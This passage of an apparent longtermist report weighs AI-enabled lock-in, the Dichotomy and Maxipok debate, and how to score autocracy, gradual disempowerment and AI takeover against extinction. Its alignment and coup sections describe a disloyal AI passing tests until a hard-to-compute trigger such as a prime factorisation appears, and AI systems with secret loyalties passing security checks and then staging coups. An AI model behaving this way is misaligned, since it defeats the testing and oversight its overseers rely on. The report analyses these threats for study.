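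Finnveden and colleagues add that entrenchment is easier to begin if it is gradual. Rulers don't have to take on the whole burden at once, have all the technology or even decide what they want to preserve. Fear alone might make them start, because if AI compresses centuries of wars and power struggles into a few years, human leaders may need extraordinary stability just to live out their natural lives. Later, the promise of a much longer life would give them a selfish reason to continue.

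Well-meaning people might do the same. A liberal government might think it reckless to leave open the chance of a fascist takeover in some later century. Finnveden and colleagues think some permanent protections could be good. They also think an institution might be designed to change only through processes its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But the tools that protect a democracy from being overthrown would also protect a tyranny.

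None of this establishes how likely lock-in is. In their report, Finnveden and colleagues mainly examine what would be feasible if powerful people wanted it, and say little about whether they would. MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread), mostly through something other than extinction or an AI takeover. *Beyond Existential Risk* rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction. These are personal judgements, not results derived from a model.

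### Drift, rivals and quarrels among rulers

Copying protects a regime only against errors that the copies don't share. In the earlier example, nine copies reduced a 1% chance of error to one in 80 million because each failed independently. But there may also be a 1% chance that the original AI system misunderstood the constitution in a way nobody noticed. If it did, all nine copies will share the misunderstanding and agree with one another, and checking them against the original won't reveal it.

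Error correction also doesn't prevent changes that come from learning. Humans seem to store their values as a tangle of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that AGI might do the same. New facts could then change what a system wants, even if its hardware never fails. There may be no clear answer to whether a new judgement corrupts the old values or sensibly applies them to a new situation.

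The last resort described in the report is to avoid new situations altogether. A regime that feared change enough could ban philosophy, then research, then all progress. This option makes Finnveden and colleagues especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. But a society that stops learning too early may never leave the planet, and the sun will end complex life here in one or two billion years. It would also give up most of the wealth and knowledge that its rulers might want, so many rulers would probably accept some risk of drift instead.

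Rivals could be harder to exclude than the argument implies. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders too, until attackers invented ways past them. The claim that star systems are easy to defend rests on physical reasoning about weapons nobody has built. A single world regime would avoid this problem but might be vulnerable to hacking. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty here is about cybersecurity, because when power is very centralised, one successful hack might cause problems everywhere. They also think a regime might have to ban AI systems more capable than its own, since its supervisors might not understand what a more capable system was doing. The regime could also meet aliens more powerful than itself.

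Stalin's copies might also fight each other for control. They would all begin with his desire for power, so each might want to be the Stalin in charge. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of any person could come into conflict. They would prefer to design a new kind of mind without goals about itself, though a dictator who handed power to one would have to trust it completely.

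A coalition faces a similar problem, because its members may agree only on keeping everyone else out of power. Rulers can also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might reflect or give up power, but he thinks both are less likely without open debate. He also thinks people who become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic.

The events these objections describe would undo different things. A civil war among Stalin's copies would still leave a copy of Stalin in power, and a regime's laws could drift for ten thousand years while its subjects remained powerless. MacAskill therefore defines lock-in by how far it narrows the range of possible futures, not by whether one particular regime survives. An analyst who wants to estimate r must first decide what counts as a reversal, because a change of ruler may happen every few centuries while the return of political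 freedom remains a one-in-a-million event.

### Can anyone fix an AI's values?

The argument depends on people being able to give an AI system chosen values and ensure that it keeps them. Researchers have not solved this *alignment problem*. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of their case than about storing information or suppressing opponents, but they argue that a regime would face an easier version of the problem than AI companies do. It could make do with AI at about human level, and because it could ban competitors, its systems could be slow and expensive. It could also accept values that were only roughly right if the alternative was leaving its project to many generations of human successors.

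The regime would still have to check that its systems were loyal. It could simulate emergencies and watch how the systems behaved. This is easier if the regime never improves its AI, because the testers can then be as capable as the system they are testing and can spot any clue that would reveal the test.

But testers can't stage every situation in advance. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of factoring a very large number into primes, which is extremely hard to do but easy to check. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw such a factorisation, then act against the regime. They suggest supervising a system whenever an input like this appears, or reading its intentions directly from its internal computations.

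Reading an AI system's intentions requires understanding how it works inside. Finnveden and colleagues cite 2020 work in which an OpenAI team understood a small part of a neural network in great detail. People could not study all of a large network that closely, although AI systems might eventually do so. More complex systems may also be harder to interpret. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a regime willing to make large sacrifices could eventually develop AGI with largely transparent thinking.

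Their optimism depends on the regime having enough time and money to solve the problem. A dominant regime might have a century for careful work, but the dictator with 10 or 20 years of power would have to rely on whatever methods existed, and a mistake could easily bring the regime down.

Poor alignment methods lower the chance that a dictator's values will last forever, but they raise the chance of a different loss that may be just as hard to reverse. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI systems will probably end up running the world. The values of those systems might keep changing for millions of years, but humans could still have no way to regain control.

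## Are there many futures between near-best and worthless?

Even a permanent regime does partial damage only if the future under it is better than worthless but well short of the best. If almost every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless, permanent losses of 20% or 30% of the future's value hardly ever happen. An analyst could then count only existential catastrophes and ignore everything milder. But if many futures lie in between, the analyst would miss much of the harm this way.

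In his 2013 reply to Beckstead's essay on trajectory changes, Bostrom defended Maxipok, his rule of thumb to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. He wrote that anyone can make a principle safer by weakening it until it becomes "do what is best", which gives no guidance, and that a useful principle has to fit the futures that are likely. He thought extinction was close to all-or-nothing, and *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his suggestion that many sufficiently good civilizations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track". But he accepted that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary by degrees, and that the value of the long-run future might vary with them.

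MacAskill and Assadi call the underlying assumption Dichotomy. In their version, the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe is almost certain to be either near zero or near one very high value, and nothing people do can produce a result in between. Maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can change the odds of the two groups of outcomes and differences in value within each group are small.

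Even if dichotomy holds, a catastrophe that civilization survives can cause a partial loss by lowering the chance of a good future. Suppose a disaster lowers that chance from 50% to 40%. If good futures are worth 100 and bad ones nothing, the expected value falls from 50 to 40, a loss of 20%, although no single future is 20% worse. An estimate of existential risk can capture this loss only if it includes the later catastrophes that the disaster makes more likely.

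### Would good civilizations converge?

Bostrom's suggestion implies that a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to how an object passing a planet either escapes its gravity or falls towards it.

One reason to expect convergence is that people soon run out of things to buy for themselves. Suppose someone gets 10 × ln(x) in satisfaction from spending x units of money on themselves, and y/1,000 from spending y units on moral goals. The next unit they spend on themselves adds 10/x, which drops below 1/1,000 once x passes 10,000. With a billion units, they would spend 99.999% on moral goals, even though they care about those goals only slightly.

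However, some selfish desires don't run out. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to own as many galaxies as possible. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive will stop caring about money once they are, but if many people want this, their combined demand has no limit. Moral goals can also be mistaken. For example, a rich civilization might spend its wealth on endless temples to a favoured god. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

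These examples show that convergence could fail, but not that the resulting futures would have intermediate value. A dictator who filled the galaxies with temples might create almost nothing of value, as Dichotomy predicts for a bad future. Rulers with mixed motives are a bigger problem for Dichotomy. One who used a third of all resources well and spent the rest on monuments would achieve about a third of the possible value. Most people have mixed motives, so such results don't seem far-fetched.

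A commenter on the paper suggested another route to convergence. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should come to agree more as they share evidence and arguments. This doesn't work for people with fixed causes. Someone devoted to helping chickens and someone devoted to helping cows could agree on every fact and still want different things.

Cultural competition might also push all surviving civilizations into the same kind of mediocre society. They would then differ little in value, and Dichotomy could hold even though they were all far from ideal. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that competition is so powerful, because future people will probably understand such pressures and be able to coordinate against them.

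### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Near-best futures would also be common if value had a fairly low ceiling. In one such theory, the value of an outcome is

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where each w is one individual's wellbeing and f always rises but never passes the ceiling. The function tanh behaves like this. If total wellbeing is 3 on some scale, tanh gives 99.5% of the maximum value, and a civilization with a million times as much wellbeing gains only another half a percentage point.

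Many people's intuitions fit this picture. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoilt Earth and beyond. By their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify trading this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of extinction.

MacAskill gave a less extreme example in a written discussion from March 2025, collected in Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. The choice is between a similar utopia for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size. If value grows in proportion to size, the gamble has twice the expected value, but he found it hard to accept. He added that views on which value grows more slowly also have serious problems, and that he wasn't excited about any view.

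The ceiling supports Dichotomy only if it is low enough for most surviving civilizations to come close to it, but high enough that the present world hasn't already done so. If the present world were already close, there would be little left to gain from survival.

A ceiling on total value also makes present choices depend on distant events. If aliens already contribute an enormous amount of wellbeing, everything humanity could add covers only a tiny stretch of the curve, and a smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. Doubling humanity's contribution would then nearly double the value it adds, so surviving futures would no longer cluster in value. This objection matters only to someone who thinks such aliens are likely and counts their wellbeing in the same total.

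Bad futures raise a more general problem. Suppose someone has filled the solar system with beings who suffer terribly throughout very long lives. Ten times as many victims would seem about ten times as bad. On that view, it makes sense to risk multiplying the victims by ten for a chance at a painless end to civilization only if that chance is above 90%.

Suppose goodness has a limit but badness does not, and one happy solar system comes close to that limit. A civilization that devoted all of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems to suffering would then be more than 10²² times as bad as a utopia is good. Even a tiny chance of this would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and promoting extinction, the opposite of what Maxipok recommends, might be one of the best things to do.

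A defender could also limit how bad a future can count as being, but would then have to accept that beyond some point, extra torture hardly matters. A commenter replies instead that vast numbers of terrible lives are unlikely because people could choose to die, unless somebody created suffering as a threat. This assumes the victims have a choice, which animals on factory farms do not have and digital minds might not have either.

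### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Dichotomy could hold without convergence or a ceiling if the best use of resources were vastly better than any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use *valorium*. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be whatever computer hardware produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilization that didn't make valorium would achieve almost nothing compared with one that did. Roughly, their test for this view is whether ordinary worthwhile uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth as much value as near-best ones.

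Whether there are many futures between near-best and worthless depends on how the best uses of matter compare with the ones people are likely to choose. Even if nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, people may still choose valuable ones, just as carmakers build working cars though almost no arrangements are cars.

Human experience gives mixed evidence. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do the same. Both could be true, since holding a newborn child may be far better than eating ice cream even if holding twins is less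 than twice as good as holding one baby.

As a further test, MacAskill and Assadi offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years of nothing good or bad. Many people would prefer the ten years. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so these people seem to doubt that the best possible experience is more than about a thousand times better than the best they have known.

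But they may be unable to imagine it. People did not evolve to be happy, and other minds might feel joys as intense as the worst human pain. MacAskill and Assadi therefore remain agnostic. Their threshold of a thousand is also high. If valorium were only a hundred times as good as ordinary uses, the view would fail their test, yet a civilization that made none would still achieve just 1% of the possible value. Doubting that valorium could be a thousand times as good does little to rule out this possibility.

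### What if different groups share the stars?

Even if valorium is a thousand times as good as anything else, some groups might make it while others don't. If its makers control 30% of the stars, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible one. Individuals might also split their own budgets between valorium and other things.

Beckstead gave an early example in the comments on his 2013 essay. A future society might divide resources according to people's wealth at the time. If people with good aims happened to be poor, the future would be permanently worse by some fraction, even though nobody had taken over the world. Conversely, raising the valorium makers' share from 30% to 31% would make the future about 3% better without preventing any existential catastrophe.

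One commenter thought division might support Dichotomy. If 10,000 equal, independent groups each had a 30% chance of making valorium, the share that made it would almost always fall between 29% and 31%. Nearly all surviving futures would then be about equally good, and the main question would be whether civilization survived until the division.

This is a good objection if the groups are independent, but they would share a history and perhaps the same AI systems. Averaging across groups makes the total more predictable, but damage that affects every group still lowers it. A disaster that lowered every group's chance from 30% to 25% would move the whole cluster down and remove about a sixth of the future's value.

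Dividing the stars among groups is less of a problem for Dichotomy if value has a low ceiling, since a modest share might be enough to reach it. This holds only if the other groups don't use their shares to produce suffering.

### Does uncertainty count against Dichotomy?

Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, presents uncertainty as perhaps the deepest problem for Dichotomy. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% chance to Dichotomy and 50% to a view on which every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The analyst should then think there is a 40% chance that the future will be worth between 10 and 90, because averaging a two-peaked distribution with a flat one leaves plenty of probability in the middle.

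MacAskill and Assadi admit that this reasoning is too quick, because more might be at stake if Dichotomy is true. Suppose the best future is worth 100 on an ordinary view and a million on the valorium view. Even with a 10% chance of being right, the valorium view accounts for about 99.9% of the best future's expected value, so the analyst should act almost as if it were true.

Whether the stakes differ depends on how to compare value between moral theories. The valorium view gets no extra weight if all theories must agree on the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, but it gets a great deal if they must instead agree on how bad it is to stub a toe. Philosophers haven't settled on a method, and some doubt that such comparisons mean anything.

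MacAskill and Assadi conclude that the stubbed-toe method also gives too much weight to extreme views. An analyst who takes a factor of a thousand seriously should also consider a hundred thousand, then ten billion. If the stakes grow faster at each step than the probability shrinks, the most extreme views always dominate the expected value, which has no finite limit.

The simple averaging argument also puts different moral theories on one scale, so anyone who rejects all comparisons between theories has to give up part of the argument. The argument is most convincing for factual uncertainty, such as whether civilizations will converge or divide up the stars, where the analyst can hold the moral theory fixed.

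### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Bostrom called Maxipok at best a rule of thumb. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic objected that a rule of thumb can't be true or false and can only give good answers more or less often than the alternatives. The critic distinguished this rule from a "strong maxipok", the claim that practically everyone trying to do the most good impartially should make Maxipok their guiding principle. The critic took the strong version to be MacAskill and Assadi's main target.

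Their version is demanding. In the decisions that matter most for the long term, it requires any action that is near-best overall to be close to near-best at preventing existential catastrophe. For example, they suggest that an action with 90% of the maximum total impact would need at least 88% of the maximum existential impact. One important exception is enough to refute this, such as a world government that removes a small extinction risk but permanently makes the future worse. A person choosing a career might still reasonably use a rule that occasionally fails.

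The critic found a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. Under this version, most things that could become locked in and lead away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible, so they would be existential catastrophes themselves. There could still be exceptions, such as a universe split equally between two groups, only one of which uses its half well.

How much a count of existential catastrophes misses depends on what share of futures fall between near-best and worthless. For example, severe lock-ins might leave 5% of the future's value and mild ones 80%.

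| Share of lock-ins that are mild | Share of the total loss that comes from mild ones |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 65% |

Ignoring mild damage makes little difference in the first row, but it leaves out most of the harm in the last. MacAskill and Assadi give good reasons to think that mild cases are possible, but don't estimate how common they are.

The critic also wanted practical guidance, because even if some actions beat Maxipok, people may not know how to find them, and those who try may not do better on average. Another commenter thought Maxipok made cooperation easier, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values should last forever. But Maxipok can also be hard to apply. A reader of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that people who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about whether to slow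 AI development or to press on and hope to solve alignment before less careful developers build something dangerous.

### Surviving but missing most of the value

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that surviving societies could miss most of the value they might have achieved, even if they looked wonderful by today's standards. A single serious moral mistake could be enough to cause this loss. For example, a society might be rich, peaceful and free for its human citizens while treating a far larger population of digital minds as property.

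They suggest thinking of the future's value as a product of many factors, not a sum. Suppose there are ten factors, such as freedom, the treatment of digital minds and the use of space. A society that scores 80% on each achieves only about 11% of the best possible value (0.8¹⁰), even though it seems to be doing well. One that scores 100% on nine factors and 1% on the tenth achieves 1%. An essay on "disappointing futures", summarised in *Existential Choices Debate Week*, similarly warned that humanity could avoid extinction and still miss more than 99% of its potential.

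This puts many survivors near the bottom of the scale, but that alone does not support Dichotomy, because a future worth 11% of the best possible one still has a great deal of value to lose. If a disaster permanently lowers one of the ten factors from 80% to 70%, the total falls by an eighth, whatever the other factors are. The fraction lost is measured against the future people could otherwise have expected, so partial damage can be common even if almost no future comes close to the best.

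Multiplying the factors is an assumption. If they were added with equal weights instead, ten scores of 80% would give 80%, and one terrible failure would lower the total by at most 10 percentage points. Freedom and good health might well add up in this way. The number of people and the quality of their lives multiply on the total view, but not on every view in population ethics.

### The Existential Choices debate

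From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum debated the statement that the next available person or dollar is better used to reduce the chance of "our" extinction than to increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. Readers voted on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Of the 80 or so commenters whose votes appeared beside their remarks, about two thirds leaned towards improving surviving futures and about a third towards preventing extinction. Many of these votes were near the middle, and commenters may not be typical of those who only voted.

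The wording makes these votes hard to interpret. "Our" meant intelligent life originating on Earth, including AI. MacAskill pointed out that if AI killed all humans and built its own civilization, this would not count as extinction, so most AI safety work belonged on the "better futures" side. In *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt voted against the statement partly for this reason, since he thought AI risk deserved the most attention. William Kiely ignored the definition and voted for the statement.

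Estimates of the danger differed widely. The researcher Fin Moorhouse put the chance of total extinction this century well below 1%. MacAskill guessed there was a 1–5% chance of reaching a point after which extinction could no longer be avoided. Greg Colbourn, a donor and campaigner for a pause in AI development, put the risk at about 90% without a global moratorium, because he expected AI to destroy the biosphere and didn't think the surviving machines would matter morally.

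Supporters of work to prevent extinction mostly appealed to what people can achieve. They argued that extinction is permanent, whereas attempts to improve values may fade, and that people with very different moral views can agree to prevent it. Tremlett, who ran the event, was also uncomfortable shaping the future according to present values, since visions that seemed fine a century ago would often seem bad today. On the other side, several participants feared that a surviving civilization would contain enormous suffering, especially among animals or digital minds. Others thought few people were working on how to reach a worthwhile future.

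MacAskill gave most weight to this neglect. Using official figures for the value of a life, he estimated that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all. He thought almost nobody would pay for better use of distant stars. Christopher Clay and Tremlett doubted that figures meant for ordinary safety decisions could be applied to a catastrophe this large. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked whether MacAskill's case depended on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was considerably more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

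Few of these arguments for preventing extinction relied on Dichotomy. One supporter accepted that raising the future from 98% to 99% of its possible value is worth as much as raising it from nothing to 1%, and voted for extinction work only because its effects seemed more predictable. MacAskill replied to such doubts that work on AI takeover had also looked nearly hopeless a decade earlier, when there was almost nowhere to donate or find a job. He said early research and new organisations had then made it practical.

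## How should AI-driven shifts be scored against extinction and full recovery?

In the Existential Choices debate, it would not have counted as extinction if an AI killed everyone and then built its own civilization. To score this, an analyst has to estimate how good the AI's civilization would be and how good humanity's future would otherwise have been. The analyst needs similar estimates when a dictator uses AI to stay in power, or when people slowly lose control of an economy that machines run.

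### What would have happened otherwise?

Suppose the best future humanity could realistically reach is worth 100 points, but people can expect only 10 on their present course. Then an autocracy takes over, and the future is worth 5. That is 95 points below the best future, but the expected future was already 90 points below it before the takeover. The autocracy removed 5 of the 10 points people could expect, so it scores 50%, while extinction would have removed all 10 and scored 100%.

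The right baseline for comparison is the future people could expect without the event. If an analyst measured from the best possible future instead, an ordinary future without any disaster would count as a 90% loss, and extinction would look only slightly worse.

The 10 in this example is close to MacAskill's estimate for surviving futures. He defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In a supplement to *Better Futures*, he and Philip Trammell give a range of estimates they consider reasonable. At one end, humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and surviving futures achieve 50% of the best feasible value. Perfecting the surviving futures would then be worth about twice as much as guaranteeing survival. At the other end, the figures are 99% and 1%, and perfecting the surviving futures would be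 worth 9,801 times as much. Their own guess is around 100 times as much.

This range matters a great deal when an analyst rates a damaged future on the same 100-point scale. If an AI civilization would be worth 1 point, the takeover that produced it scores 98% if the default future is worth 50, 90% if it is worth 10, and 0% if it is worth 1. An analyst who instead judges directly that the AI civilization would be a tenth as good as the default gets 90% without having to know how far the default falls short of the best future.

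MacAskill and Trammell measure futures against the best one and say humanity has failed to survive if the future is within 0.1 points of zero. An AI takeover that leaves 1 point therefore counts as survival, even if it removes 90% of what people could expect. They admit that it is unintuitive to count some takeovers and coups as survival and others as failure. They considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that boundary very blurry. They also think some people should be trying to improve the futures that humans don't control, which would be pointless if all of those futures were worthless.

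The baseline may be lower in the worlds where catastrophes happen. In an example from the supplement, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and a future worth 19 if it survives. A badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1. The two futures average 10. But if a catastrophe would have happened without intervention, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the future saved is worth only 1.9 on average. A takeover that left a future worth 1 would score as a 90% loss against the general average, but only a 47% loss against the future it was likely to replace.

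One commenter on MacAskill's EA Forum summary of the series, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, doubted that dangerous worlds are worse in other respects. The commenter argued that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress, so a world under a single power might be more likely to survive and less likely to flourish. MacAskill agreed about the past, but thought it unclear whether the lesson would still apply after AGI, when open societies may no longer have an advantage in science and economic growth.

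Other readers thought he was too optimistic about survival. One, who works full time on AI alignment, argued that nobody who examines the problem in detail can justify a risk of disaster below 10%. Another reader replied that people who reject the arguments for doom have little reason to join the field or publish their views, so pessimism within the field is weak evidence that the risk is high. If the pessimists are right, the default future already includes a large chance of an AI takeover, so other kinds of damage reduce its expected value by less than they seem to.

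*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response to the series, objects that his model of multiplied factors leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one where people spread suffering wild animals through space. Such futures can make scores very unstable. If the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −80, its expected value is 10, and an event that makes both outcomes 5 points worse cuts that value in half. If the bad outcome is −90 instead, the expected value is 5, and the same event reduces it to zero.

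### Five cases on one scale

The scores below are illustrative and assume that the default future has positive value, which counts as 100%. Most scores in the first three rows are the chance that the damage lasts multiplied by its size. The scores in the last two rows are 100% minus the value of the future under AI, assuming humans never regain control.

| Case | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
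| AI-caused disaster with many deaths | 1% × 10% = 0.1% | 2% × 20% = 0.4% | 25% × 20% + 5% = 10% |
| Autocracy entrenched by AI | 30% × 20% = 6% | 90% × 50% = 45% | 95% × 90% = 85.5% |
| Gradual loss of human influence | 50% × 10% = 5% | 80% × 60% = 48% | 95% × 100% = 95% |
| AI takeover, humans alive | 100% − 86% = 14% | 100% − 14.5% = 85.5% | 100% − 0% = 100% |
| AI takeover, humans killed, AI civilization continues | 100% − 80% = 20% | 100% − 10% = 90% | 100% − 0% = 100% |

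Full recovery would score about 0% and clean extinction 100%. Some versions of these cases fall outside the low and high values.

### A disaster that kills many people

In the GiveWell post, Beckstead wrote that a disaster caused by people misusing advanced AI, for example to upset the balance of power between countries, might be at least as likely as extinction caused by a misaligned AI. He called this his most debatable comparison. Such a disaster could kill hundreds of millions of people, but its score depends on what happens to the survivors' descendants.

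In the central case, civilization has a 98% chance of recovering fully and a 2% chance of ending up permanently 20% worse, which gives a score of 0.4%. This calculation leaves out extinction and permanent collapse. A 1% chance of either would raise the score to 1.4%, so the central value fits only a disaster that almost certainly leaves civilization able to rebuild. The high value uses the probabilities from the earlier four-branch tree, where collapse and extinction contribute 5 percentage points.

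Which countries suffer most also matters. MacAskill thinks a nuclear war would do great long-term harm by destroying many leading democracies, because today's world is more democratic than he would expect on average if history were rerun many times. A war that AI caused or worsened could do the same. If such a war raised the chance of a lasting 20% loss from 2% to 10%, the score would rise from 0.4% to 2%.

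A disaster could affect the long run even more by changing how people handle AI afterwards. Suppose there was already a 10% chance of a later AI takeover that would score 90%. If the disaster frightened governments into precautions that cut this chance to 9%, the expected value of the future would rise by about 1%, more than twice the central loss. If governments instead rushed to build military AI and the chance rose to 11%, the expected value would fall by about another 1%. Beckstead's doubt that one kind of disaster teaches people about another applies less here, because an AI disaster would warn people about AI.

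### An autocracy that AI keeps in power

Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove this limit on their power, even in an established democracy.

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.
- The head of an AI company could have its systems build secret loyalties into their successors. Military robots might then pass every security test and stage a coup after the army deploys them.
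- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. By 2030, a company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of a system better than human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

A coup leader might need only a small part of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Afterwards the leader could replace even close allies with AI. If the coup happened in the country that led in AI, the leader might go on to control other countries, and could use AI to hold power indefinitely.

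The central score of 45% assumes that the regime already rules the world, has a 90% chance of lasting for the rest of the future, and would halve the future's value if it lasted. It also assumes that the regime would do no lasting damage if it fell. If a coup in one country had a one-in-three chance of leading to world rule, and otherwise did no lasting damage, the coup would score 15%.

The 50% loss is an average over very different rulers. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that the value of a permanent dictatorship could range from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what the dictator wants. The average is sensitive to the worst rulers. If one permanent regime in ten created a future worth −100 and the other nine each created one worth 50, the average would fall from 50 to 35, and the autocracy's score would rise from 45% to 58.5%.

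MacAskill thinks the people who become dictators are more likely than average to produce such outcomes, for example by torturing their enemies for entertainment. A dictatorship would also lose the benefits of trade between people with different moral views. Suppose one group cares mainly about preserving nature on Earth and another wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds. Both groups can get nearly everything they want by agreeing to leave each other alone. A dictator who shares neither aim has no need to bargain with them.

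MacAskill has also argued in the other direction. If the future's value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a real chance of a near-best outcome can be better than the certainty of a mediocre one. Suppose the default future is worth 10 out of 100, and a dictator has a 20% chance of creating one worth 90 but otherwise creates nothing of value. The dictatorship then has an expected value of 18, which is 80% more than the default. At a 10% chance, its expected value is 9, which is 10% less. Having a single decision-maker may help if the future's value is the product of many factors, since one person might get them all right or all wrong together. MacAskill feels torn about this argument and shares the usual presumption in favour of liberal, decentralised societies. The argument depends on dictators having a considerable chance of near-perfect values, which is hard to reconcile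 with his own description of the people who seek such power.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises the related problem that evidence a change will last does not show whether the change is good. Immortal people might keep their mistakes forever, or they might have time to learn from them. The score therefore needs the argument about dictators' personalities, because the technology that keeps dictators in power does not show how they would use that power.

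### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Workers' pay is about 60% of US GDP and consumer spending is about 70%, so most companies employ people to make things that other people want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even harmful ideologies need living believers to spread them, which limits how much harm these ideologies can do.

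AI could remove this dependence in small steps. Companies that insist on human workers and managers lose business to companies that don't. As wages fall, people have less influence on the economy through what they buy. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some oil-rich states today. AI systems may also write most of what people read, and increasingly write for each other.

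Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to rely on a government that no longer needs them. If people ask the state to protect their culture from AI, they give it more control over what they think. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that civilization could still head towards outcomes nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake.

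The score depends mainly on how far disempowerment goes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the world's resources. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new ways to make and share their art but little influence over the countries around them. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get food, land and energy in an economy that doesn't need them, and may eventually die out.

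A simple formula covers both. If people control a share h of all resources, and AI systems use the rest q times as well as people would have, the fraction of value kept is

h + (1 − h) × q

In the central case, people control 20% of resources and the rest produces a quarter of the value it otherwise would have, so the future keeps 40% of its value. Multiplying the 60% loss by an 80% chance that people never regain control gives a score of 48%. In the low case, people keep half of all resources and AI systems produce 80% of the value that the other half otherwise would have, so the loss is 10%. An even chance of reversal lowers the score to 5%. The high case assumes that people lose control of all resources and that AI systems create nothing of value.

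Comparing this future with the present would miss the loss. Kulveit and colleagues say even a prosperous version would be an enormous loss of human potential, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own goals. They imagine vast computing centres doing calculations that mean nothing to people. If AI systems can have good lives, and those calculations include happy minds, q could be much higher. The future could then lose little of its value even if people lost most of their power.

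*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. In one scenario it examines, AI weakens political and economic systems and makes them more likely to collapse. A collapse might also stop the AI progress that was disempowering people. The survivors would then face the ordinary problem of recovery, so the event would belong in the first row of the table instead of the third.

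### When AI takes over

Unlike clean extinction, an AI takeover would probably leave a successor civilization. As Shulman noted in his 2015 comment on the GiveWell post, the long-run loss would then depend mostly on what that civilization was like.

Greaves thinks humans have special importance among Earth's species because they combine intelligence with an unusually high capacity for wellbeing. If AI systems with both qualities replaced humans, she thinks the result need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even an AI that felt nothing might create many other beings with good lives.

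If the AI civilization is worth 10% of the human alternative, a takeover that kills everyone scores 90%. If it is worth 80%, the score is 20%, and if it is worth more than the human alternative, the score is negative. If the civilization worth 10% also has an even chance of dying out before it achieves anything, its expected value falls to 5% and the score rises to 95%.

The score covers only the value of the future, so a score of 20% would not make it acceptable to kill eight billion people, and people who reject the killing on other grounds need not dispute the number. The philosopher Peter Singer said in an interview that in a war between humans and aliens, he would side with the aliens if they could be happier on Earth. One reader of MacAskill's post quoted this to support the view that a world of happy digital minds could be good even if humans lost power, and another found it chilling.

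If the AI lets humans live, as when it conserves them like giant pandas, how much this helps depends on the resources they control. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, people confined to one of them add almost nothing to the total. The central case gives humans 5% of all resources and assumes that the AI gets a tenth as much value from the other 95% as people would. The future then keeps 14.5% of its value, and the takeover scores 85.5%, only slightly less than one that kills everyone. The low case gives humans 30% of resources and assumes that the AI gets 80% as much value from the rest as people would.

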